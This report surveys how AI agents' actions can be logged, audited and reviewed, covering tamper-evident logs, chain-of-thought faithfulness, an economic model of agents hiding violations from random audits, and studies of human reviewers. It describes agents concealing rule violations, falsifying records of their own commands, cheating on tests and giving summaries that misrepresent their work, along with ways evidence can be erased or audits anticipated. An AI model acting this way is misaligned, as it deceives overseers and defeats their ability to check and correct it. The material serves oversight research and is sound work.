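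With these default settings, the log of the email run would contain the database query, the outside query and the final email. It would probably also contain the blocked attempt, recorded as a tool call that ended in an error. That would make four of the five actions, one more than in the invented log. But the entries would have little more than half of the necessary fields, and the company could not check compliance with any of its three rules. For example, it would know that the agent had sent an email, but not who received it.

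The defaults suit engineers, who want to find faults and control costs without filling their monitoring systems with customers' data. For an audit, the company would have to switch on the optional fields, store them securely and add fields for approvals and the person behind each task. The standard format makes an audit easier once the right fields are there, but following it is not enough to make an agent auditable.

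The format is also still changing. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), written for a company that sells software for managing agents, reports that the project moved its AI conventions into a separate repository in June 2026 and had not made an official release there by 21 August. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to the AI conventions in every version from 1.37 to 1.41. Some are useful to auditors, such as the addition in version 1.41 of a way to record a whole workflow, but others make old and new logs harder to compare. Version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider, and OpenTelemetry says existing software should keep using the older names by default. An auditor who searches a company's logs for only one name may therefore miss the entries recorded under the other.

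### Joining logs across organisations

A shared format helps most when a workflow crosses from one organisation to another. Wang describes OpenTelemetry's conventions for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Under these conventions, an agent that calls a tool on another company's server sends the identifier of its trace with the request. If the other company stores the identifier, an investigator can later match the two logs without guessing from timestamps.

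By combining two logs, an auditor can answer questions that neither log could settle alone, because the proposition about missing fields applies to all the entries the auditor can obtain. Suppose the outside service kept the request it received at 09:03 and its reply. Adding those two fields raises the share of necessary fields in the email log from 75% to about 92%, and the auditor can determine whether the agent sent a customer's name to the service. The auditor still can't determine whether the agent followed the rule on approvals, because the employee's approval happened inside the company and the service has no record of it.

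The join fails if any party drops the identifier or keeps no log. Companies often send their agents' requests through a gateway, a single program that controls and records traffic to models and tools. Wang warns that a gateway's log leaves out planning and tool use inside the agent's own software, as well as any call that bypasses the gateway. The identifier also shows only that two entries belong to the same task, not who authorised it, so the chain of responsibility needs its own fields. Nian and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem for workflows with several agents, because a complete chain seems to require every developer to describe events in the same way.

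These arrangements are easiest within one company and hardest on the open web, where there may be no orchestration layer and so nobody responsible for keeping the logs consistent. Reid and colleagues also describe a middle case, in which several organisations run agents under agreed rules. The operator of a shared marketplace could make logs and identifiers a condition of entry, but members would still have different interests, and a company would have a reason to withhold a log that revealed its own mistake.

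Even willing partners may be unable to hand over their logs, which can contain other customers' data and trade secrets. Nian and colleagues ask, but do not answer, whether several parties could reach a joint verdict without any of them seeing the whole record. For some rules, one party could check its own log and report only the result. The outside service, for example, could report whether the 09:03 request contained a name. Rules that depend on events in both logs are harder to check. One such rule is that an agent must never contact an outside service after opening private data unless it has first removed the private parts. Checking this requires knowing the order of the database query, the removal and the outside request, and each party has only some of those entries.

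## Whether the record can be trusted

A log can contain every field that a company's rules refer to and still mislead an auditor. Someone may have altered it, it may omit part of what happened, or it may contain an agent's false account of its own reasons. These problems need different remedies. For example, cryptography can reveal that someone altered an entry, but not that an event was never logged.

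### Detecting alterations

Many logs are ordinary files or database tables that an administrator can edit without leaving a trace. Only two of the eleven earlier designs that Nian and colleagues compared would reveal tampering with their records. The simplest improvement is an append-only log, which accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone delete or reorder old ones. An outsider still has to trust the software that enforces this and the people who run it.

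A hash chain gives the outsider something to check. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code. The same text always produces the same code, a tiny change produces a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code. In a hash chain, the software computes each entry's code from the entry's text and the previous entry's code. With H for the hash function and ⊕ for joining texts, a chain of three entries is:

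h₁ = H(entry 1)

h₂ = H(entry 2 ⊕ h₁)

h₃ = H(entry 3 ⊕ h₂)

Suppose instead that nobody approved the customer email, and a manager later edits the log to hide this. The codes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Original text | Stored code | Text after the edit | Recomputed code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:02 Customer database queried | 7c1e | Unchanged | 7c1e |
| 2 | 09:06 Approval: none | b402 | 09:06 Approval: given | 19fa |
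| 3 | 09:07 Email sent | e85d | Unchanged | 3d70 |

An auditor who recomputes the codes gets 19fa for the second entry, but the log has b402. If the manager had replaced b402 too, the third entry would no longer match, because its stored code was based on b402. If the manager had also replaced all the later codes, the chain would be consistent but would end in 3d70 instead of e85d. An auditor could notice that change only by having the original final code from another source.

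Digital signatures make such a replacement harder. The logging software signs each entry with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A manager without the secret key can't sign a false entry. Nian and colleagues put signed records at the top of their scale because a third party can check them without relying on the original system. But the company usually controls the key, so it could sign a second version of its own log.

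An independent witness closes this gap by regularly receiving the log's latest code and storing it with the time. If the witness received e85d at 09:10, the company can't later pass off a log that ends in 3d70 as the original. The witness doesn't need to see any emails. But it can't detect changes made before it received the code, so a company that sends one code a day has up to a day to alter an entry.

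For large logs, *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) recommends a design used in certificate transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. The software hashes the entries' codes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single code, the root, remains. The witness stores the root. To prove that one email is in a log of a million entries, the company needs to supply only about 20 codes, since log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 20. Another short proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's. The company can therefore prove that an entry is genuine without handing over other customers' data.

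### Evidence grades

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit's evidence from 0 to 3, according to the strongest party whose tampering it would survive. They also give the audit two other grades, one for who controls the auditor and one for whether the auditor's AI shares components with the agent.

| Grade | Evidence | Tampering it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account | None |
| 1 | Logs that the provider controls | Changes by the agent |
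| 2 | Signed entries in a log with an outside witness | Also later changes by the operator, host or provider |
| 3 | The same, from software whose identity the hardware has certified | Also entries that the provider fabricated before the witness received the code |

A grade 2 log can still be false from the start. The provider could run software that writes a false approval, signs it and promptly sends the code to the witness. At grade 3, the software runs in a sealed part of the processor, and the hardware signs a statement identifying the software that is running. The auditor checks that this statement matches the published software and that the key used to sign the log belongs to that software. These checks show which program wrote the entries, but not that it behaved correctly. Anyone who broke the hardware's protection could also still forge entries.

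An audit gets the grade of the weakest record its opinion relies on. If the database query has a grade 2 record but the only evidence of approval is the agent's statement that "the employee agreed", an opinion that relies on both gets grade 0. Nian and colleagues use a different scale, on which a log signed only by the company reaches the top level. Such a log gets grade 1 here because there is no witness to notice if the company signs a second version.

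The grade an auditor needs depends on whom the auditor suspects. A manager who wonders whether the agent falsified its log can rely on grade 1, as long as the agent has no access to the log. Grade 1 is little help to the email's recipient, who suspects the company, because the company can edit the log.

Ghanem and Al-Bander illustrate this with a hypothetical agent that checks invoices. In their calculation, even a regulator-appointed auditor who uses a different AI model from the agent's never discovers that an operator has rewritten a provider-controlled log. With signatures and a witness, the auditor always detects the change. These results follow from the calculation's assumptions, and the researchers did not test any deployed agents. None of the four faults in their main calculation requires grade 3 to detect, but when they add records fabricated from the start, no arrangement below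 grade 3 detects them.

The higher grades are worse for privacy because they require companies to keep more records, and in a durable form. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest protecting only the records that an audit opinion would depend on.

### Protected but incomplete records

A hash chain reveals the removal of an entry from the middle, but not the absence of an event that the software never logged. The three-entry chain above has no entry for the agent's query to the outside service at 09:03, yet its codes would still match, and a witness could confirm that nobody had changed anything since.

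Ghanem and Al-Bander cite measurements by Certisyn, a provider of verification infrastructure, that show how this can happen by accident. Certisyn made 4,734 observations of 3,413 public web addresses and computed a hash of what it read. Its program stopped reading at 8,388,608 bytes (8 megabytes). For 74 addresses, what it read was exactly that long, so the program may have cut it off. Another eight were compressed, and the program had cut them at the limit before they were unpacked. Certisyn excluded all 82 addresses, about 2.4% of those it observed. A hash of half a page is still a valid hash, and a company could sign it, have it witnessed and produce it on certified hardware. The hash would then have grade 3 but would be evidence about only half the page.

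Certisyn also found 298 pages whose hash had changed between observations. Of these, 294 had the same number of bytes as before, so comparing only lengths would have missed those changes. An auditor who compared two copies of a log by counting their entries could miss changes in the same way.

These figures come from web pages, so they don't measure how often agents' logs are incomplete. They also come from a company with a commercial interest in verification.

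A log can also accurately record a request that differs from what the computer ran. Coding agents work largely by writing commands for a shell, a program that runs typed commands, and software between the agent and the shell can change the text. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) measured these changes in data that included 47,828 shell calls from 261 real work sessions. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the tool that runs shell commands changed 12.0% of the calls that contained code, special characters or long text. When the change affected backslashes, the wrong action ran with no reported error in 80.7% of cases. An auditor who read only the agent's request would then be checking a command that never ran. For consequential commands, the log should contain both the request and the text that the computer executed.

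As a general remedy, Ghanem and Al-Bander propose, following Certisyn, that each record on which an opinion rests should declare its scope in three fields:

- whether the observation finished
- the population from which it was drawn
- what was left out, with a reason for each kind of exclusion

For the email agent, the log could include a note that recording continued until the run ended, that the log covers every tool call that passed through the company's gateway, and that it leaves out calls within the agent's own software because the gateway can't record them. An auditor would then know that the log can't show whether the agent contacted a service by another route. If a record doesn't include a description of its scope, the auditor may draw conclusions only about the activity that was recorded.

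The declaration of scope is separate from the evidence grade. Each grade adds protection to the one below, but a higher grade doesn't guarantee a complete record. Even certified hardware can leave things out, and someone can still tamper with a complete record. An audit report would therefore give both the grade and the share of important records with a declared scope.

The company writes the declaration and may get it wrong, especially if its software has failed without anyone noticing. For example, the company might declare that its log covers every email the agent sent. If the log has 211 emails and the email provider has 214, the declaration is false, no matter how well the company has protected the 211 entries.

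### The agent's stated reasons

A protected log can show exactly what an agent wrote about its reasons, but not whether those were its real reasons. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what drove the model's answer. In the most common test, a model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with a hint pointing to a particular option, such as a remark that the user believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint.

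In a 2025 study for Anthropic, Yanda Chen and colleagues found that models usually did not acknowledge the hints that had influenced them. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When training rewarded models for using hints, they learned to use them more but mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) summarises the study as showing that reading the chain of thought can flag bad behaviour but cannot rule it out.

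Also in 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues found an exception in Google's Gemini models. They compared simple hints, which stated an answer, with complex hints, which gave a rule for calculating one. The models often followed simple hints without mentioning them. They rarely followed complex hints, and when they did, they often wrote down the calculation. The explanation is that a model can't use a complex hint without working out the answer in writing.

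In 2026, Young tested twelve models with publicly available weights on 498 questions, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged it in between 39.7% and 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers, so an auditor who sees only the answer may miss many acknowledgements. The exact rates are uncertain because what counts as an acknowledgement is a matter of judgement. In earlier work on the same cases, Young found that three classification methods gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

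*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, October 2026) repeated the comparison of simple and complex hints with eleven models. For each model, it used 60 science questions that the model could usually answer correctly. It measured how often the model chose the hinted wrong answer without mentioning the hint, minus how often it chose that answer when there was no hint. For simple hints, the difference ranged from 3 percentage points in two open models to 38 in GPT-5.5. For complex hints, it was close to zero in most models and 5 points in GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints fairly often, but almost always said so.

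Emmons's finding therefore seems to hold beyond Gemini, but what a model has to work out in writing depends on the model. Written reasoning improved GPT-5.5's accuracy on multiplications of large numbers by 44 to 56 percentage points, but improved Opus 4.8's by 12 at most. As models learn to do more without writing, fewer influences on an answer will have to appear in the text. Dhoot and colleagues did find that models often mentioned hints they could have used silently. But nobody had told the models to hide anything, and the researchers warn that models may stop mentioning such hints if training discourages it. The experiment also can't distinguish a model that is unable to use a complex hint from one that could use it but doesn't once it has to reason openly.

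Answering multiple-choice questions is quite different from the work agents do. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) examined 6,743 cases in which agents recommended a supplier that lacked a certification required by a rule. The agent's stated reasoning mentioned the rule in 96% of these cases and discussed only cost, quality or delivery in the other 4%. This is much more encouraging than the results on hints, but the study measured something easier, because an agent can mention a rule without explaining why it broke it, and some of these agents did. A model that breaks fewer rules is also not necessarily easier to audit. The model with the second-best compliance had the highest share of violations in which the reasoning didn't mention the rule, at 7.4%.

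How much an auditor can infer from silence depends on these rates. Suppose there is a probability p that an improper influence affected a decision, and that the agent mentions such an influence with probability m when it is present and never invents one. If the agent mentions nothing, the probability that the influence was present is

p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)]

If an auditor starts at p = 0.5, silence lowers the probability to 38% for Young's least forthcoming model and to 9% for the most forthcoming. Silence is therefore some evidence, but an auditor can't say how much without knowing how often that model discloses on that kind of task.

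An agent's written reasoning is most useful to an auditor when it contains an admission. If the agent writes that a rule forbids full database queries and that it will make one anyway, the auditor can be fairly confident that it took the rule into account, and can check the log for the query. A respectable reason for an action deserves less weight. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models can keep writing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer, so some of the text may play no part in the decision.

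### How audits can encourage concealment

The quality of the evidence may depend on how often anyone checks it, a possibility not covered so far. Gans and Holden (2026) examine it in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, using an economic model of a provider that audits an agent at random. The agent chooses between an authorised and an unauthorised action. If it chooses the unauthorised one, it also decides how much effort to put into hiding it.

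A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the model works. Let the authorised action be worth zero to the agent. An unauthorised action is then worth

g − c − a·d·S

where g is the gain from the violation, c the cost of hiding it, a the probability of an audit, d the probability that an audit finds the violation, and S the penalty. Suppose S is 100. An audit finds an open violation 90% of the time. Hiding the violation costs the agent 4 and lowers this to 30%.

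| Share of runs audited | Agent that would gain 5 | Agent that would gain 10 | Chance of catching the second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Violates openly | Violates openly | 4.5% |
| 10% | Complies | Violates and hides it | 3% |
| 25% | Complies | Complies | No violation |

Doubling the audit rate from 5% to 10% of runs deters the agent with less to gain. The other agent starts to hide its violations, and the chance of catching it falls even though the provider checks twice as many runs. A provider that looked only at the number of violations found would overestimate how much the problem had shrunk.

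To deter the second agent, the provider has to audit more than (10 − 4) / (0.3 × 100) = 20% of runs. With a penalty of 1,000, slightly more than 2% would be enough. But if the agent could give up 4 to erase all the evidence, d would be zero and the agent would always gain 6 from the violation, whatever the penalty and however often the provider audits.

Gans and Holden conclude that rare audits can deter every kind of agent in their model if evidence of the violation survives attempts to hide it, the agent can't find out before acting whether it will be audited, and the provider can impose penalties larger than the loss of the task's reward. Employers can't raise penalties without limit for human staff, who have limited wealth and can resign, but an AI provider writes the agent's training objective and can set the penalty at any level. However, if the agent can use resources to learn which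 runs will be audited, larger penalties can't reduce the audit rate needed for deterrence below a certain minimum.

Tasks that the agent can't complete honestly create a further problem. Suppose stopping earns nothing, cheating takes no effort or resources, and the only penalty for it is losing a reward the agent wouldn't have earned anyway. Cheating is then never worse for the agent than stopping. Gans and Holden suggest giving the agent credit for stopping, which makes cheating less attractive even when the evidence is poor. They apply the model to an incident in July 2026, in which some of OpenAI's agents falsified records of their own commands during security tests.

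*Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) uses a separate mathematical model to make a similar prediction about training. Penalties can favour hidden cheating over open cheating on tasks the agent recognises as unsolvable. The share of runs flagged as cheating then falls, as if the penalty had worked. When the agent is confident it can solve the task, honest work is the better option and the penalty has its intended effect.

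Both papers are theoretical, and Nordqvist (2026) points out in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* that Gans and Holden's result is a prediction, not a measured failure rate. Gans and Holden assume that the agent knows the odds of an audit and chooses whatever best serves its objective, which may not be true of real agents. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tested whether AI models would cheat to pass a set of software tests. A warning that someone would review the work deterred only one model, but a single sentence stating the rule stopped all of them from cheating. Gans and Holden themselves note that a penalty written into an agent's objective need not change which actions it prefers, and that hiding a violation may take none of the agent's own resources if it uses the provider's.

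The model also describes a provider that sets the agent's objective, but the company in the email case probably bought its agent and can't decide what it was trained to avoid. Auditing more runs may therefore not deter the agent. The company can still keep the log where the agent has no permission to change it, and choose runs for audit only after they have finished, so the agent can't find out in advance which ones will be audited.

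## How well one person can check an agent's work

Even when a company has a trustworthy record, someone has to judge what is in it. In the simplest arrangement, one person checks one agent's work, like the employee who approves the customer email. The employee can approve the email with a click, but an effective review requires them to notice that something needs checking, find evidence that could tell a good email from a bad one, read that evidence correctly, and have the power to stop or correct the email.

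A reviewer can miss a problem in an agent's work, or notice it and be unable to fix it. An employee might open the agent's database query without realising that "all fields" includes a customer's medical notes. Another might realise this but have no way to change the query. The approval log looks the same in both cases, so to measure how well people review agents, researchers have to plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch.

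### An experiment with hidden defects

For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of AI, eight of them students. The interviewees said they checked less when the stakes were low, when they were in a hurry or when the AI had done well so far. Some did this deliberately, while others realised it only afterwards, including one who became more careful after the AI cited an article that didn't exist. Several had kept replying to the agent without evaluating anything, saying "yes" or "no" or asking it to fix whatever had failed.

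In the experiment that followed, 36 people with at least basic Python programming skills each completed six short tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct program, one with a visible failure and one with a silent defect. A visible failure made the built-in tests fail and came with a comment explaining the problem. Programs with a silent defect passed the tests, but the researchers had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The researchers recorded these actions, eye movements and heart measurements. After each task, they asked participants how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work and how confident they were that the program met every requirement.

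Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was almost as high when they failed as when they succeeded, so reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to whether they fixed the defect. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat more informative, averaging 4.1 for the defects they fixed and 3.5 for the others. They also spent longer on tasks where they dealt with the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 for the rest, although the longer figure includes time spent on the repair. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably indicate whether they had succeeded.

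The rate ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, so the overall 39% is not a general rate for human reviewers. One participant also admitted to trying less hard because nothing important depended on the result. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of their silent defects, and the six beginners fixed 17%. People who often delegated work to agents did no better than those who rarely did.

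### Where the checks went wrong

In one task, the program had to add up a member's charges, some of which had been refunded or cancelled. Its silent defect was that it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see the problem at once, because the balance should have been zero.

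Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each participant got with each silent defect:

| Stage | Cases that reached it |
|---|---|
| The program had a silent defect | 71 |
| The participant did some checking beyond the built-in tests | 65 |
| The participant checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| The check produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| The participant recognised the defect | 30 |
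| The participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a check aimed at a specific risk. Of the 43 failures, 29 happened because the participant never tested anything specific to the task. In the other 14, the participant tested the wrong risk, misread the evidence or could not make the repair. Nearly everyone did some checking, but often the defective program would pass the check. Some participants relied on the agent to work out what could go wrong, for instance by asking it to handle unusual cases or write the tests. This can work, but only if the person understands what the tests leave out.

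Between the rounds, participants saw how their first three programs had done. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They recognised the defect in 54% of cases, up from 31%, but they did not check more often, and their confidence hardly changed. Everyone received this feedback, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of practice.

A visible failure also seemed to make people more alert, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

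### Shortcuts at work

Someone taking part in an experiment has little else to do, whereas a developer at work has deadlines. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. These developers did much of their supervising before the agent started, by restricting what it could do, agreeing a plan with it and splitting the work into small pieces. They rarely watched it run. Most of their checking came afterwards, and for this they had four shortcuts:

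- They took the agent's plan as an account of what it had done.
- They treated code that passed its tests as correct.
- They skimmed the agent's output and explanations for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know.

The second shortcut fails to catch silent defects. The fourth removes the skill that helped participants most in the experiment. One developer had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said every line "looked legit".

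The first and third shortcuts depend on the agent's own account. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such accounts with the logs of 5,851 real coding sessions. The agent's closing summary mentioned about one action in eleven. A language model given only the summary could recover roughly a fifth of the log, and human readers might do better or worse. These figures alone don't show a fault, because a summary is supposed to leave things out. But summaries were equally sparse whether or not a person later had to correct the work, so a sparse summary is not a warning sign. The further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its summary tended to resemble the plan instead of the work. A developer who compares the summary with the plan may therefore find that they match even though the agent did something else.

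Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, since nobody could follow everything an agent does. Several practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also skipped the agent's reasoning because there was too much of it, and one said that following it closely turned a user into "more of a maintainer of AI". If checking an agent's work takes as long as doing it, the agent saves no time. But one developer in Dhanorkar's study read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on knowing how the code worked. The developers in that study also gave their agents fairly small tasks, and the same shortcuts would be riskier on long ones.

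### Whether overseeing wears people down

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them ("oversight degrades the overseer"). Catching an agent's errors takes attention, an understanding of what the agent is doing, and skill in the underlying work. People who hand the work to an agent get less practice at it, and a stream of approval requests tires them until they stop reading what they approve. They are then least prepared for the rare serious error. The decline could also reinforce itself. If developers train agents on people's approvals, and tired people approve whatever is easy to skim, training will favour confident summaries that discourage a closer look.

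The argument builds on older research. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating routine work leaves people to step in when something goes wrong but takes away the experience they need to do it. Later studies found that people monitor a reliable system less closely, which researchers call automation complacency, and struggle to take over when they have lost track of what it is doing. The drop in defects fixed after a single correct program may be an example of complacency.

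Much of the evidence in Mitchell and colleagues' position paper comes from other kinds of automation, AI writing tools and users' descriptions of their own fatigue. The coding experiment supports their claim that reviewers need skill in the underlying work. It doesn't show a decline in performance, since participants improved during the session and frequent users of agents did no worse than others. But one session can't show how months of approving emails would affect the employee.

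They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent asks for permission in the middle of a plan that the user has to keep in mind. That difference makes checking an agent harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it. The improvement in the second round suggests that people can learn, at least when someone shows them their results. But in ordinary work, an employee who approves a bad email may never find out that it was bad.

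Some of the paper's remedies would supply that feedback. A company can plant known errors among the items for approval and give reviewers who miss them a break or more training. It can ask reviewers to write down their own decision before they see the agent's, rotate them between tasks, and have them regularly do the work without AI. It can also make sure that whoever approves an output doesn't benefit from approving it. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results to judge the reviewers' performance.

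### Testing the proposed tools

Reid and colleagues recommend four aids for people reviewing several agents' work: readable summaries of each handoff, a graph of how information moves between agents, tools for searching logs, and drills in which reviewers reconstruct a finished workflow. Researchers have tried aids like the first three with people, mostly in small studies, but have come close to trying the drills only by accident.

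A handoff summary would state in a fixed form which agent gave a task to which other agent, what the task was, why it was given and what background information came with it. The closest test is of *DiLLS* (2026), a program that summarises the work of a group of agents at three levels: the plan, the actions within it and the individual operations. Twelve people each examined one failed run with the program and another with a plain display. In 20 minutes they reported an average of 3.67 failures with the summaries and 2.25 without, and they agreed with each other more often when they had the summaries. The study had no answer key, so it could not establish how many of the reported failures were real. Participants had to find out why each run had produced a wrong answer, so the study tested how well they could diagnose a known failure but not whether they would have noticed it.

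Summaries worked less well when people had to notice problems themselves. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 12 employees of a technology company used an agent that operates a web browser and displays its steps with short summaries. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve final answers were wrong. In six runs, the agent failed to find a child's ticket price and estimated it instead. Half of the people affected noticed this, and none of them arrived at the right answer.

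The evidence on graphs is mixed. *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turned completed runs into graphs that let reviewers open each step to see its inputs and outputs. Twenty regular users of agents judged whether tasks such as screening CVs had succeeded. They were right in 15 of 23 sessions with the graph and 7 of 23 without it. The graph helped most when the error changed the graph's shape. In one run, the agent swapped the destinations of two groups of news articles, and five of six people noticed with the graph, compared with one of six without it. The graph helped much less when the agent accepted a fictional place in a CV as European, which three of six people noticed with the graph and two of six without it.

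In a second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a flowchart was the worst of three designs. People caught 39% of wrong answers with it, against 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Several said they accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable. People used the designs on different tasks, so the comparison is rough. Both studies can be right if a graph exposes a missing or misdirected step but makes a badly executed step look reasonable. A graph of the email run could show that the agent skipped the approval, but the private detail would be hidden inside a box labelled "draft email".

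Another weakness of Wu's figures is that every run in the test contained an error, so a participant who rejected everything would have had a perfect score. The graph may have made people more suspicious as well as better at spotting errors. People who looked only at the output were right in 1 of 10 sessions, while people who also compared the output with the graph and other evidence were right in 11 of 13. Neither study tested the kind of graph Reid and colleagues propose, which shows information passing between many agents.

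Search tools are already available commercially, but according to *AgentStepper* (2026), the usual log viewers still show a run as one long sequence of events, even when users can search and filter it. None of these experiments tested search on its own. Search suits a reviewer who already has a specific question, but most failures in the coding experiment came from not knowing what to look for.

For the drills, Reid and colleagues suggest asking reviewers what happened in a completed workflow, why it happened, what evidence the agents used and where someone could have stepped in. The company would then measure accuracy, speed, missed handoffs and the reviewers' confidence. Wu and colleagues similarly asked participants to describe the agent's main steps. People without the graph recalled 78% of the steps but judged only 30% of the runs correctly. With the graph, the figures were 94% and 65%.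 A reviewer can therefore describe a run well and still miss what was wrong with it, so a drill that scores only the description could overstate how well reviewers catch errors. Planting an error in the workflow would improve the drill by testing whether they find it.

### The case for better interfaces and selective review

An optimist could argue that most of these reviewers had poor tools and too much to read. The best results support this. Wu's graph more than doubled the rate of correct judgements, and Jyu and colleagues' small test of a graph display showed an even larger gain.

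Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested this view in their third study. They combined the checklist with links to the agent's steps and screenshots, and 12 new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the old one. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants who caught a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the old one. Accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the old one, a difference of two answers out of 48. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. Their confidence when they accepted a wrong answer averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old one. The green ticks beside the requirements may have contributed to the extra confidence. With so few participants, the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

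Selective review is more promising because it deals with the shortage of time. Suppose the email agent drafts 200 emails a day and the employee has two hours to check them, or 36 seconds each. If software approves those it classifies as harmless and sends the other 12 to the employee, the employee has ten minutes for each. Suppose the employee catches 10% of bad emails in 36 seconds and 60% in ten minutes. If the software sends the employee a share r of the bad emails, selective review catches 0.6r of them, which is better than checking everything if r is more than one sixth. At r = 0.8 it catches 48%, almost five times as many, but more than half of the bad emails still go out.

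The result depends on how the software chooses what a person reviews. People already look harder at work that seems important or suspicious, but they have no reason to suspect a silent defect. Reid and colleagues would instead choose by possible harm, with automatic rules handling actions that are low in risk and easy to undo, and a person reviewing those that are irreversible, unfamiliar or high in impact. They would also limit each reviewer's load, and slow the agents down or add reviewers when the queue exceeds that limit. Reviewers would have the authority to pause a workflow, withdraw an agent's access or reverse its actions. Mitchell and colleagues accept that such tools are necessary but doubt that they are sufficient, because no interface prevents fatigue during a long session or gives reviewers expertise they lack.

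All of this applies only to people who can see the agent's work. The customer whose private details went out in the email can't, unless the company shares its record or the law gives the customer a right to see it.

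## What the law requires to be logged and disclosed

Whether the customer can find out how private details got into the agent's email depends on three separate legal ideas. A duty to keep records requires a company to preserve evidence. A duty to publish requires it to release information to everyone. A right to an explanation lets an individual demand an account of a decision about them. A company can satisfy one of these and have no obligations under the others. For example, it could keep complete logs for six months, then delete them without showing them to the customer.

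| Legal idea | Main example | Who owes it | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping records | EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Developers and deployers of high-risk systems | Regulators, who can demand the logs |
| Publishing | California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | The public; incident reports go to the state |
| Explaining a decision | EU AI Act, Article 86; EU data protection law, Article 15 | The deployer; whoever controls the personal data | The person affected |

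### Logs under the EU AI Act

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) reserves most of its duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment or lending. Its logging rule, set out in full in the European Commission's *Article 12*, requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must include events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to monitoring by the developer (which the Act calls the "provider") after the sale, and to monitoring by the deployer during use.

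Article 12 lists the fields to be logged for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result. For any other high-risk agent, the provider has to work out which events are relevant. A provider might log only tool calls, while a regulator might insist on approvals as well. Technical standards should eventually settle such points, but they are late, which is one reason the European Parliament and Council amended the Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

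Article 12 also doesn't require protection against later changes to the log. A compliant log may get only grade 1 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, because the provider could edit it.

Article 19, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya in *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 gives deployers the same duty. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. Both duties cover only logs that the provider or deployer controls. If a bank's agent runs on another firm's platform and only the platform stores the tool calls, the bank has no duty to keep them. A firm that supplies an ordinary tool, such as an address lookup, is usually neither provider nor deployer of the high-risk system, so these articles don't require it to log anything.

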